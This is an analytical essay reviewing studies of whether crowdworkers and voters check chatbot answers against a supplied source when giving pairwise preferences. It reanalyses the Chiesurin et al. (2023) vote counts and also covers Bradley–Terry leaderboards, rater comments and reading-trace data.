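# Whether crowdsourced raters check factual grounding when comparing chatbot answers

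## What are raters asked to judge, and what does it mean for an answer to be grounded?

Chatbot developers often have to decide which of two systems answers better. Open-ended questions rarely have an answer key, so developers ask people to compare the answers. A rater reads two answers to the same question, usually without knowing which system wrote which, and picks the better one. This judgement is called a pairwise preference, and it is a standard way to evaluate chatbots.

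Many of the questions are requests for information, so the quality of an answer depends partly on whether a source supports it. A rater can establish that only by comparing the answer with the source, but can vote with one click without doing so.

### The task on the screen

In *The Dangers of trusting Stochastic Parrots*, Chiesurin, Dimakopoulos and colleagues (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to compare two answers to the last question in a conversation between a person and a question-answering system. Workers also saw a Wikipedia passage that contained the information asked for. They selected one answer, or ticked a box to say that both were of high quality or both of low quality, and could explain their choice in an optional comment. The 115 workers could each do up to 40 tasks, at 29 cents per task.

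The instructions tell workers to read the conversation carefully and "find a reason to select one answer over the other". They mention the passage in only one sentence, "A document to back up the claims made in the answers is provided." That sentence doesn't tell workers to check the answers against the document, and a trusting worker could take it as an assurance that the document supports both answers. The experiment therefore shows how raters treat a source when they aren't required to use it.

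*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a free public voting site where any visitor can type any question, read answers from two anonymous models side by side, and vote for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. The designers chose comparisons over absolute scores because they thought they were unlikely to get so many strangers to apply the same grading standard. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes.

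These visitors wrote the question themselves and may want the answer, which is a reason to expect more care from them than from a hired worker judging someone else's conversation. But the ordinary version of the site supplies no passage to check the answer against, so a visitor who doubts it has to look elsewhere. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) put web-searching models on the same site, with citations in the answers that visitors can click to open the source.

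Some projects recruit experts instead. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the voting format to questions about scientific literature. Its first votes came from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. They compared answers that cited retrieved papers, and they could add a written reason for their choice.

In a paper like that of Chiesurin and colleagues, votes show which of a few systems people prefer, and they may have no further use. Votes on a public site feed a leaderboard. LMArena, as the organisation behind Chatbot Arena later called itself, tells visitors that their preferences have already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. The site depends on votes, so it has reason to emphasise their influence, but developers do use preferences in training. They collect preferences, train a second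 model (a reward model) to predict them, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn high predicted scores. LMArena wrote in 2024 that most language models are optimised against a reward model or a judging model that approximates human preference. If the original raters never opened the source, a chatbot trained this way is not directly rewarded for sticking to it.

### Plausible, grounded, faithful, factual

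Everyday talk about "accuracy" runs together several properties that an answer can have separately.

An answer is plausible if it is a sensible continuation of the conversation, judged without the source. Chiesurin and colleagues enforced this by having two annotators rate plausibility before the interface showed them the document. A plausible answer may have no support in the source. In one dialogue that Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) set out to repair in *FAITHDIAL*, a person who is afraid of sharks asks "Do you surf?" and the other speaker, who is supposed to be a bot, enthusiastically says yes. The reply is plausible, but the passage supplied for it only explains what surfing is.

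An answer is grounded if the supplied source states it, in the same words or in a paraphrase. In the formal version given by Dziri and colleagues, an answer passes if one or more statements in the source entail it, meaning that those statements cannot all be true while the answer is false. This condition applies to the whole answer, so one unsupported clause makes the answer fail.

Dziri and colleagues use the word "faithful" for this property, and other researchers use "attribution". Chiesurin and colleagues define "faithful" more strictly. For them, an answer must be grounded and must also answer the question and follow from the dialogue. In their example, the conversation has been about European countries, the document is about European capitals, and the question is "What is the capital of Spain?" The answer "Castellano" is grounded if the word occurs in the document, but it is wrong because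 Castellano is a language.

The example also shows that word matching is a loose test of grounding. A single word makes no claim on its own, so no document can entail it. Combined with the question, the answer claims that the capital of Spain is Castellano, which the document would not support. The formal definition that Chiesurin and colleagues adopt therefore refers to an answer's "explicature", roughly its meaning once the context has filled in what the speaker left out.

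An answer is factual if it is true in the world, whatever the source contains. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) gives an example of an answer that is factual but not grounded. Asked where the pop group One Direction are from, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered London, which the supplied text supports, and added Mullingar, a town in Ireland, which is correct but not in the supplied text. An answer can also be grounded but false if it repeats an out-of-date passage.

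Raters can check an answer against a passage just by reading carefully, but checking it against the world takes knowledge or a search. An experiment that shows raters the passage is a lenient test of them, because it makes the check about as easy as it can be. A vote for an ungrounded answer can still be reasonable, since a rater who knows about Mullingar may like the fuller answer. Chiesurin and colleagues often saw added information that could have been true, but left fact-checking it to later work.

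Linguists use "grounding" in an unrelated sense, for the process by which two speakers make sure they understand each other, for example by repeating some of the other person's words. The paper by Chiesurin and colleagues uses both senses, which can confuse a reader. The contrast between them is close to the paper's main concern, which is that an answer that echoes the question sounds as though the system has understood, whether or not the passage supports any of the answer.

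### From votes to scores

A pile of votes becomes a ranking through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every model a score s. The Bradley–Terry model then sets the probability that model A beats model B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Only the differences between scores matter, so analysts can fix one model's score at zero and use logistic regression to find the other scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

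Rearranged, the formula gives the score difference as the natural logarithm of the odds. If A wins 70 of 100 votes against B, the odds are 70 to 30, and A's score is ln(70/30), or 0.85, higher than B's. If B wins 60 of 100 against a third model, C, B's score is ln(60/40), or 0.41, higher than C's. A's score is then about 1.25 higher than C's, so the formula gives A a 78% chance of winning a vote against C, even if no rater has compared the two. Leaderboards usually rescale the scores to the Elo scale used in chess, on which one unit of s is worth about 174 points.

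| Share of votes won | Score difference | Difference in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 147 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 241 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 382 |

The basic formula does not allow for ties, so Zhao and colleagues enter every vote twice and count half of the tie entries as wins for each model. The formula also does not account for differences between raters. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) objects that aggregate rankings average over all users and so assume that they share the same preferences. This objection is relevant to source-checking, because if only a tenth of raters check carefully, the ranking will mostly reflect the votes of the others.

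What makes the model useful for studying raters is that analysts can add features of the answers to it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, did this for length and for formatting such as headers, bold type and lists. With one added feature z, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γz))

For length, z starts from the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, which keeps the measure proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) are nearly the same length, and their ratio is 0.02. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens also differ by 20 tokens, but their ratio is 0.33.

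The regression estimates the coefficient γ together with the models' scores. If γ is zero, length makes no difference after accounting for those scores. If it is positive, the longer answer tends to win, and each model's score describes how it would fare against rivals writing at equal length. Miroyan and colleagues report a γ of 0.334 for length on Search Arena. Between two models with equal scores, an answer one unit longer would then win about 58% of the time instead of 50%. The amount of text in one unit depends on how the analysts normalise length, so coefficients are easier to compare within one analysis than across sites.

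Citation count can enter the regression in the same way. Miroyan and colleagues also counted separately the citations whose linked page supports the attached claim, those whose page is irrelevant to it, and those whose page contradicts it. If voters checked the pages, we would expect only supporting citations to help an answer win. These counts take more work than measuring other features. A program can measure length and formatting from the text alone, and it can also record loading time, another feature in the regression behind Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*. But a person or a language model has to read a page to determine whether it supports a claim, and Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to do this for only about 800 conversations.

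These coefficients are correlations, so a positive coefficient on length does not prove that raters vote for length itself. Li and colleagues point out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Similarly, better-researched answers may contain more citations. A randomised experiment that changed only the length, or only the citations, would give stronger evidence of what influences raters than any regression on existing votes.

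### Looking, detecting, weighing

A vote without a comment records which answer the voter chose, but not why. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) offer a simple model of how voters decide. In their model, the voter forms an impression of each answer's quality, rejects both if neither reaches a personal threshold, and otherwise picks the one that seems better. The impression depends partly on how closely the voter examines the answers.

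That scrutiny would include checking the answer against the source, which can fail in several ways. The rater may never look at the source, or may look but miss that the answer disagrees with it. A rater who notices the disagreement may still give it little weight and vote for the answer because it is fuller or clearer.

Suppose the unfaithful answer in a pair is the more attractive one, so it loses a vote only when a rater checks its grounding, notices the problem and cares enough to vote against it. If half of the raters check, half of those notice, and half of those vote against it, the unfaithful answer loses one vote in eight. It would lose the same share if every rater checked and noticed but seven in eight still preferred it. In the first case, most raters miss the problem, and better instructions or more time might help. In the second, they all see it, but most disagree with the experimenters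 about what makes a good answer, so it is less obvious that they need help.

Each step needs different evidence. Comments and clicks are imperfect evidence of looking, since a rater can read a passage without commenting on it or open a link without reading the page. The best way to find out whether people can detect a mismatch is to ask them directly. Dziri and colleagues did this with workers who had passed a 20-question test. When three further workers reviewed the same 500 replies, they agreed substantially on how each reply related to its source (0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They could agree and still be wrong, but the result suggests that prepared crowdworkers can check grounding when that is their task. Weighing is the hardest step to observe, because it requires a rater who has demonstrably noticed the problem and then votes.

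A vote for the faithful answer is only weak evidence that the rater checked its grounding. The rater may have already known the fact or found the other answer implausible, and a rater choosing at random would pick the faithful answer half the time. Comparisons are therefore most informative when the unfaithful answer reads better.

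## When the source is on the screen, do raters choose the faithful answer?

Chiesurin and colleagues' preference experiment comes close to such a comparison, because two of its three systems tended to write fuller but less faithful answers than the third.

### The systems and the labels

The questions came from TopiOCQA, a collection of conversations in which one person asks questions that move between related topics and gets answers based on Wikipedia. Chiesurin and colleagues used its development set of 205 conversations and 2,514 turns. Each question comes with a human answer and a "gold" passage. The crowdworkers later saw this passage.

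In the baseline system, DPR+FiD, the Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) searches Wikipedia for passages likely to contain the answer, and Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) writes an answer from them. This FiD model was trained on TopiOCQA, so it wrote in the terse style of that dataset's human answers. The second system, DPR+GPT-3, used the same retriever but put the passages and the conversation into a prompt for GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. The third was GPT-3 without retrieval, which received only the conversation and relied on its training. Chiesurin and colleagues chose not to fine-tune GPT-3 because the untuned model was closer to what an ordinary user would encounter.

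Two annotators, one hired and one an author of the paper, then labelled 500 answers from each system and 500 human answers. They ran several pilot rounds until they had resolved their disagreements. Their instructions told them to read as if they were proofreading. Unlike the crowdworkers who later voted, they were also warned that answers "may appear very fluent and well-formed, but contain slight inaccuracies".

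| Answers from | Mean length in words | Sentence fragments | Plausible | Grounded | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR+FiD (baseline) | 9.1 | 64.6% | 97.2% | 62.4% | 57.8% |
| DPR+GPT-3 | 24.4 | 13.9% | 100.0% | 46.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-3 without retrieval | 20.1 | 12.5% | 91.6% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Human | 11.2 | 57.0% | 99.8% | 98.6% | 93.0% |

The annotators compared every answer with the gold passage, which the systems did not necessarily have. DPR+GPT-3 could follow a retrieved passage closely and still be labeled "unfaithful" because the gold passage didn't contain the same information. For GPT-3 without retrieval, the label only shows whether its answer happened to match a passage it had never received. This is harsh on the systems, but the labels are still a fair standard for the voters, who had the gold passage in front of them.

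### How the crowdworkers voted

For the preference task, Chiesurin and colleagues took 250 of the labelled items and paired the baseline's answer with each of the three alternatives. Five workers judged each pair, for a total of 1,250 judgements per comparison.

| Comparison | Answer | Times selected | Faithful | Unfaithful | Faithful share of selections | Faithful share of the 500 labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
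| 1 | DPR+GPT-3 | 883 (70.6%) | 459 | 424 | 52% | 39.6% |
| 1 | DPR+FiD | 417 (33.4%) | 354 | 63 | 85% | 57.8% |
| 2 | GPT-3 | 559 (44.7%) | 186 | 373 | 33% | 22.0% |
| 2 | DPR+FiD | 539 (43.1%) | 451 | 88 | 84% | 57.8% |
| 3 | Human | 931 (74.5%) | 879 | 52 | 94% | 93.0% |
| 3 | DPR+FiD | 578 (46.2%) | 547 | 31 | 95% | 57.8% |

Workers also rejected both answers in 153, 173 and 109 judgements in the three comparisons. The percentages in each comparison add up to more than 100 because workers could select both answers, which counts as one selection for each. In the first comparison, 883, 417 and 153 add up to 1,453, or 203 more than the number of judgements, so workers must have selected both answers 203 times. The same subtraction gives 21 for the second comparison and 368 for the third.

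When workers picked only one of the two answers, DPR+GPT-3 beat the baseline 680 to 214, and the human answers beat it 563 to 210. GPT-3 without retrieval roughly tied with the baseline, 538 to 518.

Against the same opponent, DPR+GPT-3 did about as well as the human writers, although only 40% of its answers were faithful, compared with 93% of theirs. If we count "both" and "neither" as half a win for each side, DPR+GPT-3 wins 69% of its comparisons and the human answers win 64%. A Bradley–Terry ranking built from these votes would put DPR+GPT-3 first. This result is stronger than the one the paper emphasises because it doesn't depend on knowing which answers in which pairs were faithful.

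### Did they prefer unfaithful answers?

In every comparison in the table, workers selected faithful answers more often than unfaithful ones. Even among the selected DPR+GPT-3 answers, slightly more than half were faithful. The table therefore doesn't support what Chiesurin and colleagues describe as their most striking result, that workers "preferred unfaithful responses over faithful ones", or rejected both, despite having the passage.

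The larger problem is that the table counts each answer separately from its rival. Only pairs with exactly one faithful answer can show whether raters choose it, and the paper doesn't report those pairs separately. A worker who picked an unfaithful DPR+GPT-3 answer over an equally unfaithful baseline answer had no better-supported answer to choose.

Pairs in which both answers were unfaithful could account for many of the 424 selections of unfaithful DPR+GPT-3 answers. Among the 500 labelled items, 42% of the baseline's answers and 60% of DPR+GPT-3's were unfaithful. If the two systems had failed independently, both would have been unfaithful on about a quarter of the questions. They probably failed together more often than that, because they shared a retriever and neither could use a passage the retriever had missed.

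If the 250 items had the same rates as the 500, and DPR+GPT-3 failed on every question the baseline failed on, the published counts could have arisen without any worker choosing an unfaithful answer over a faithful one. Workers were very unlikely to have been that careful, but because the counts allow for it, they don't establish that workers preferred unfaithful answers.

The last two columns of the table offer an indirect test. If workers had been indifferent to faithfulness and to everything that goes with it, the answers they selected would have been faithful about as often as the answers they saw. For all three systems, the selected answers were faithful more often than the labelled ones (52% against 39.6% for DPR+GPT-3), which suggests some sensitivity to faithfulness.

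Unfortunately, the 39.6% describes the 500 labelled answers, and workers voted on only half of them. The paper describes that half as "a sample of 250 faithful and unfaithful instances", which could mean a random draw or a deliberate mixture. The conclusion depends heavily on which it was:

| Faithful share of DPR+GPT-3 answers in the sample | Faithful answers selected | Unfaithful answers selected |
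|---|---|---|
| 39.6%, as in the 500 | 93% of the time | 56% of the time |
| 50%, a balanced sample | 73% | 68% |
| 52% | 71% | 71% |

If the items were drawn at random, the share of faithful answers would probably be within a few points of the first row, and workers would then have been clearly sensitive to faithfulness. If the sample was balanced, they would hardly have been sensitive at all. The vote counts don't show which kind of sample was used, because they only narrow the faithful share to between 37% and 66%. Each item received five judgements, so 459 selections of faithful answers require at least 92 faithful items, and 424 selections of unfaithful answers require at least 85 unfaithful ones.

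The votes for the baseline are harder to explain by sampling. In the first comparison, 85% of its selected answers were faithful. To produce that figure by itself, the sample would have needed about 212 faithful baseline answers and 38 unfaithful ones, from a pool of 289 faithful and 211 unfaithful. The paper mentions only one sample. If all three comparisons used the same 250 questions, the baseline's answers were the same each time, yet the faithful share of its selected answers rose to 95% when the alternative was a human answer. Workers must then have favoured the faithful baseline answers in at least that comparison.

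The same assumption also gives the best evidence for the paper's own reading. Workers selected faithful baseline answers 547 times when the alternative was a human answer, but only 354 times when it came from DPR+GPT-3, which was usually unfaithful. That is about a third fewer selections for the same answers, with the same support in the passage. It is unknown how many of the lost selections went to unfaithful answers.

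### Length, correctness and small errors

The systems differed in more than faithfulness. DPR+GPT-3's answers were almost three times as long as the baseline's and mostly in full sentences, while about two thirds of the baseline's answers were fragments. We can't tell from the votes in the first comparison how much each of these differences affected raters' choices.

Two other comparisons come closer to holding form constant. Human answers were nearly as short as the baseline's, and more than half were also fragments, but they were faithful far more often, and workers clearly preferred them. GPT-3's answers took much the same form with and without retrieval. Without retrieval, the share of its answers that were faithful fell from 39.6% to 22.0%, and the share of judgements in which workers chose it fell from 70.6% to 44.7%. Some of its answers were also implausible, but these made up only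 8.4% of the labelled answers, so they could explain at most about a third of the drop in how often workers chose it.

So the content of the answers did matter to workers, though they could have judged some of it without checking the passage.

Another, more charitable explanation for DPR+GPT-3's success is that its answers may often have contained the fact the person wanted. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* tested a later model, GPT-3.5, on the same development questions with retrieved passages. Its answers contained on average 67% of the words in the human reference answer, compared with 62% for FiD. This measure favours longer answers, but it agreed with human judgements of correctness better than the paper's other word-matching measures did. A system can therefore be more correct than the baseline but less faithful if it gives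 the right answer and then adds unsupported material. Chiesurin and colleagues often saw such additions.

One of the TopiOCQA questions in that later paper asks how fast dragonflies fly. The passage gives a maximum speed of 22–34 miles per hour, an average cruising speed of 9.9 miles per hour, and a forward speed of 100 body-lengths per second. GPT-3.5 correctly gave the body-lengths figure, which was also in the human answer, but it put the maximum at around 30 miles per hour and the cruising speed at about 10–15. Annotators marked its answer as partially supported. Finding the error means comparing several numbers, and a rater who found it might reasonably still prefer the answer to a bare fragment. A count like that of Chiesurin and colleagues would treat a vote for such an answer the same as a vote for a complete fabrication.

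A quick look at the passage may not have helped much either, because a worker skimming for familiar words would have found more of them in the answers of the less faithful system, DPR+GPT-3. Its answers scored 28.4 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the gold passage, against 21.3 for the baseline's. The later paper found a slightly negative correlation between this measure and human judgements of faithfulness.

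Workers in the experiment still selected unfaithful answers with the source on the screen, doing so for DPR+GPT-3 in 34% of judgements and for GPT-3 without retrieval in 30%. A system's popularity with these workers was also a poor guide to how faithful it was. The experiment doesn't show how often a worker chose an unfaithful answer when a faithful one was available, or whether the workers who did so had noticed the problem. Neither can be determined from the published counts alone, though the first could be determined by breaking down the same votes by type of pair.

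### Later experiments with a source on the screen

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current models, but several newer studies showed raters a source and asked which answer they preferred. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a small check on human preferences that is one of the closest in design. Eight annotators each compared 12 pairs of conversations, with the supporting text on the screen, and picked the better answer or marked the two as equally good. They marked the answers as equal in 39 of the 96 comparisons, and in the other 57 they agreed 41 times with a language model's ranking of the answers by correctness.

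That is 72% (95% confidence interval 59% to 82%), so these annotators did better than chance. However, the check was meant to validate the language model as a judge, and some of the 16 disagreements may be the model's mistakes. Another limitation is that the annotators ranked answers by correctness, which an annotator can sometimes recognise without reading the source.

*MTRAG* (2025) is closer in subject because it also concerns conversations with a question-answering system. Three skilled annotators saw each conversation with its relevant passages and compared answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and a human-edited reference. They also scored every answer from 1 to 4 on four qualities, including faithfulness. The reference answers won 59.3% of their comparisons and scored 3.8 for faithfulness, while the two models won about 47–48% and scored 3.5. All three sources scored almost the same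 for naturalness. The preferred answers were more faithful, but they were also more complete.

The pattern is weaker for individual answers. An automatic measure of faithfulness agreed well with the annotators' faithfulness scores, but its correlation with their preferences was 0.01. Even annotators who had just rated an answer's faithfulness seem to have based many of their preferences on something else.

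An example from the same paper suggests why they might. A user asked how many films the Marvel character Doctor Strange appears in. GPT-4o listed a film that exists but isn't in the passages, so part of its answer was ungrounded. The reference answer listed *The Amazing Spider-Man* as a film, but the passage mentions it as a comic in which the character appeared. A rater who knows the films could reasonably prefer GPT-4o's answer. Raters would miss the error in the reference if they trusted it because it was human-edited.

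The most recent evidence comes from *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), which compared human summaries of documents with summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Crowdworkers saw the source and all six summaries together, without knowing that one was human. They scored each summary for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked the six. Three workers judged the summaries for each of 1,820 documents or document sets.

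The human summaries ranked above each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. Workers rated them more informative and more faithful, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, but less coherent than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The less fluent text won, which is the opposite of the usual worry about raters. But because the human summaries also scored higher on informativeness, the ranking doesn't show how much faithfulness contributed.

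These workers were also carefully selected. Liu and colleagues required a university education and had candidates score 20 sample documents that experts had already scored. Candidates could take part only if their scores correlated well with the experts' on every quality, including faithfulness. Of 787 candidates, 167 passed. The result shows that selected crowdworkers can favour more faithful texts over more fluent ones when they have to score faithfulness. The 2023 workers had not passed such a test and did not have to score faithfulness.

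A much larger crowd study, *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025), did not ask workers to judge whether answers were factually correct or consistent with their sources. The researchers said this would require an in-depth comparison of the answer with its sources. They collected 47,320 pairwise judgements from 420 workers on answers written from retrieved passages, half by freelance writers and half by GPT-4o. Workers judged overall quality and specific qualities such as coverage and coherence.

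In that study, GPT-4o's answers received an average grade of 4.2 out of 6 for overall quality, against 2.8 for the human ones. The difference in the quality of the human writing could be enough to explain why it won in the other study and lost in this one, even if considering the source had no effect on raters' choices. The freelancers in Gienapp and colleagues spent about ten minutes on each answer, for $2.50, while many of the human summaries in the other study came from editors and official publications.

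People seem able to judge faithfulness when researchers ask about it directly. *RAG-Zeval* (2025) describes a dataset in which ChatGPT answered questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, once with the relevant text and once without it. This is similar to comparing GPT-3 with and without retrieval. Two annotators judged which answer was more faithful to the source and agreed 95% of the time.

Crowdworkers in an earlier study found faithfulness harder to judge. Vakulenko, Kiesel and Fröbe (2022), in *SCAI-QReCC Shared Task on Conversational Question Answering*, thought full passages were too long for crowdworkers to read, so they extracted short pieces of evidence. They paid 12 cents per faithfulness judgement, twice the rate for plausibility, because it took more reading. Pairs of workers agreed that 386 of 578 answers were faithful and that 21 were not. They presumably disagreed about the other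 171 (30%), even though the researchers had selected reliable workers and shortened the source.

Anyone who repeated the 2023 experiment today might also find few unfaithful answers to show raters. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) reports that three annotators gave 100 answers from a retrieval system in commercial use an average faithfulness score of 4.78 out of 5. The scores varied so little that they barely distinguished one answer from another. Raters comparing two answers from such a system would rarely see an unfaithful one, so their votes would reveal little about whether they check answers against the source. A useful replication would have to insert errors deliberately, which would also let the experimenters match the two answers in length and style.

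## How often do raters refer to the source, and do they read what they judge?

Vote counts don't show whether a worker who chose an unfaithful answer had looked at the passage. To find out, Chiesurin and colleagues turned to the workers' optional comments and counted, in an appendix, how many comments referred to the document. Other researchers have recorded what raters look at while they compare answers, which is better evidence of reading, but those raters had no source to read.

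### What the workers wrote

Workers left 2,170 comments, of which 286 (13%) explicitly referred to the document. The share depended heavily on which answer the worker had chosen.

| Worker's choice | Comments | Refer to the document | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A GPT-3 system over the baseline | 558 | 27 | 4.8% |
| The baseline | 359 | 76 | 21.2% |
| All other comments | 1,253 | 183 | 14.6% |
| Total | 2,170 | 286 | 13.2% |

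The paper prints the 4.8% as 4%. It doesn't describe the other 1,253 comments, but they probably came from comparisons with human answers and from workers who selected both answers or neither.

Workers who preferred GPT-3 mostly gave other reasons, such as the amount and variety of information or the conversational style. Chiesurin and colleagues don't report how often workers gave each reason.

The paper presents the count as an analysis of how often workers "looked at the grounded document". But a worker can read a passage without mentioning it, and the instructions for the comment box made this more likely. The instructions told workers to be specific about "which parts of the question and answers mattered" and didn't mention the document. A worker who had checked a date against the passage could follow them by writing that the other answer had the wrong date, and the count would miss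 the check. A worker can also write that an answer matches the document after only a glance at it, but that seems less common, so 13% is probably closer to a minimum for the share of commenters who looked than to an estimate.

At most 58% of the 3,750 judgements in the three comparisons came with a comment, and workers who skip the optional comment box may also skip reading the optional passage. The missing comments don't explain the difference between the two groups, though. If the 359 comments all come from comparisons with GPT-3, workers commented at similar rates on their votes for the baseline (49%) and for GPT-3 (46%).

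A better explanation is that workers who chose the faithful answer had more reason to cite the passage, because it supported their choice. Suppose that half of the workers in each group read the passage, and that these readers mention it 42% of the time if they chose the baseline and 10% of the time if they chose GPT-3. Then 21% and 5% of all comments in the two groups would mention the passage, almost exactly as in the table, even though both groups read it equally often.

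In the first two rows, workers who chose the baseline wrote 76 (74%) of the 103 comments that mention the document, but only 283 (35%) of the 814 that don't. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap, even though a single worker could have written up to 40 of the comments. We would expect this pattern if checking the passage changed workers' votes, but also if workers voted first and then looked for something to justify the vote. We can't tell from the comments which explanation is right.

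In their comments, workers who chose GPT-3 rarely gave the passage as a reason. They may never have looked at it, or they may have looked and cared more about getting a fuller answer.

### Reasons in other preference data

Much larger collections of written reasons exist, because some companies that train reward models ask raters to justify every choice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) presents one from the chip maker NVIDIA. Three to five raters compared each pair of answers and explained their preferences in about 100 words on average. The researchers took one explanation for each of 6,618 pairs and had a language model decide, separately for each factor, whether the explanation discussed that factor.

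| The explanation discusses how ... the answers were | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| informative | 63.7% |
| well written | 38.0% |
| relevant | 36.7% |
| rigorous | 22.3% |
| concise | 19.7% |
| truthful | 16.0% |
| well supported | 13.3% |

Raters discussed how informative the answers were about four times as often as how truthful they were, even though their guidelines ranked correctness above formatting and clarity, and second only to following the user's instructions. The guidelines also told them to search the internet when they were unsure, and they had already scored each answer for correctness before choosing between them. However, they were given no source, so "well supported" could refer to an answer's arguments or examples as well as to outside evidence.

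The 16% figure may understate how many raters cared about accuracy, because a rater has little reason to discuss truthfulness when both answers are true. The figure also depends on the wording of the question put to the language model. When the question asked about "correctness or completeness", the share rose to 61.4%, but this category includes complaints that an answer left something out. A simple search for words related to correctness found them in 12.9% of the same explanations, even though the word list included "informative" and "missing".

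Raters may also discuss a factor that doesn't decide their vote. In one example explanation from the guidelines, the rater notes that both answers about photosynthesis are correct, then prefers one for its style, formatting and additional facts. The language model should count this as a discussion of correctness, although correctness didn't decide the vote.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later NVIDIA collection, gathered preferences on more than 40,000 pairs of answers from over 6,400 raters. It encouraged raters to check claims with a search engine and required them to explain the helpfulness score they gave each answer. But the guidelines told them to leave out any links they had used for fact-checking, so a rater could have checked sources without the explanation showing it.

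A smaller study of film recommendations, *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022), sorted 200 comments from workers who had rated whole conversations, to find what they considered beyond the six qualities the study asked about. The main considerations it lists are the system's opinions, natural conversation, a good suggestion at the end, repetition, and the user's behaviour. Accuracy isn't among them, but I wouldn't expect it to be, because a film recommendation is rarely true or false.

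Another approach is to work out why raters disagree about a pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Diverging Preferences* for HelpSteer2 and a second collection, MultiPref. The researchers judged the causes themselves rather than taking them from the raters, and a pair could have several. They attributed 44% of the disagreements in HelpSteer2 and 38% in MultiPref to differences in how much detail raters wanted, and 24% and 14% to errors in the answers, including made-up facts.

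These figures show that some raters don't penalise errors that others do. They don't show how often errors affect votes in general, since an error that every rater penalises causes no disagreement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that errors can be hard to detect, or that raters may differ in how much they think an error matters, but a disagreement alone doesn't show which happened.

Raters have described pairwise voting as a way to avoid some of this work. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected about 90,000 human evaluations in ten Indian languages, some of them pairwise votes and some scores for single answers. Voters recorded a spoken reason for each choice, but the main results don't include a breakdown of those reasons. The researchers also asked three raters per language about the work. Most found pairwise voting easier because they didn't have to evaluate every aspect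 of an answer in detail. Scoring single answers took longer, partly because raters had to search online to check for made-up content.

This is a small sample of opinions, but it is some of the most direct evidence that the format itself discourages checking. Unlike a rater who has to score an answer for hallucination, a rater who only has to pick a winner can stop as soon as one answer seems better, without finding out whether it contains any.

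The votes fit this account only partly. When human raters had marked both answers as hallucinated, voters still picked a winner 53% of the time. That can be reasonable, because one bad answer may be less wrong or more useful than another. The other 47% were ties. Watts and colleagues read through a few ties and found that people did seem able to detect hallucinations. GPT-4 picked a winner in 87% of the same pairs.

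### Recording what raters read

Raters' comments include only what they choose to report, so recording what they read is more direct. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues built a voting page that blurred all the text except the part under the rater's mouse pointer. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers from an older Anthropic collection. The researchers recruited 300 people on Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and had each person judge ten pairs, so that each pair had three raters.

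The page had separate sections for the prompt (the conversation so far) and each of the two answers. The researchers counted a section as re-read if the rater left it and later came back for at least a second. Raters re-read at least one section in 54% of trials. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials, to the prompt in 26.1%, and to the rejected answer in 25.4%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% went back to their chosen answer last, which looks like a final check before voting.

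On average, raters moved between sections 2.47 times. Seeing all three sections takes at least two moves, so a typical rater read through the page once and went back about half the time. This may be enough for judging helpfulness, because the prompts averaged only 84 words and a rater can easily remember a short question. Checking an answer against a passage usually takes more moves, because the rater has to find a claim in the answer, look for it in the passage, and return for the next claim. If raters moved around a page with a source as little as they did here, they could hardly check more than one or two claims.

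Raters also left parts of the answers unread. The answers averaged 130 to 140 words, and raters skipped an average of 21.7 words (roughly 16%) in those they rejected and 15.6 (roughly 11%) in those they chose. Most of the skipped words were near the end. By a stricter measure, which counts a word only if the pointer stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds, raters covered 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of those in the prompt. Full coverage is unlikely by this measure because readers pass quickly over words such as "the".

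de Langis and colleagues think that raters often recognise the weaker answer partway through and stop reading it. This is an efficient way to judge whether an answer is relevant or clear. It is a poor way to judge grounding, because a long answer can begin with a supported fact and end with an invented one. Skipping probably had a smaller effect in the 2023 experiment, where even the longest answers averaged only 24 words. Current chatbots often write far more than that.

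PreferRead gives little support for using disagreement between raters to identify careless readers. Pairs of raters who agreed had covered 58% of the words, and pairs who disagreed had covered 57%. Two people who both stop halfway through can easily agree on which answer looked better. Raters who agreed were more likely to have re-read something, while those who went back and forth between the two answers were more likely to disagree, perhaps because the choice was difficult.

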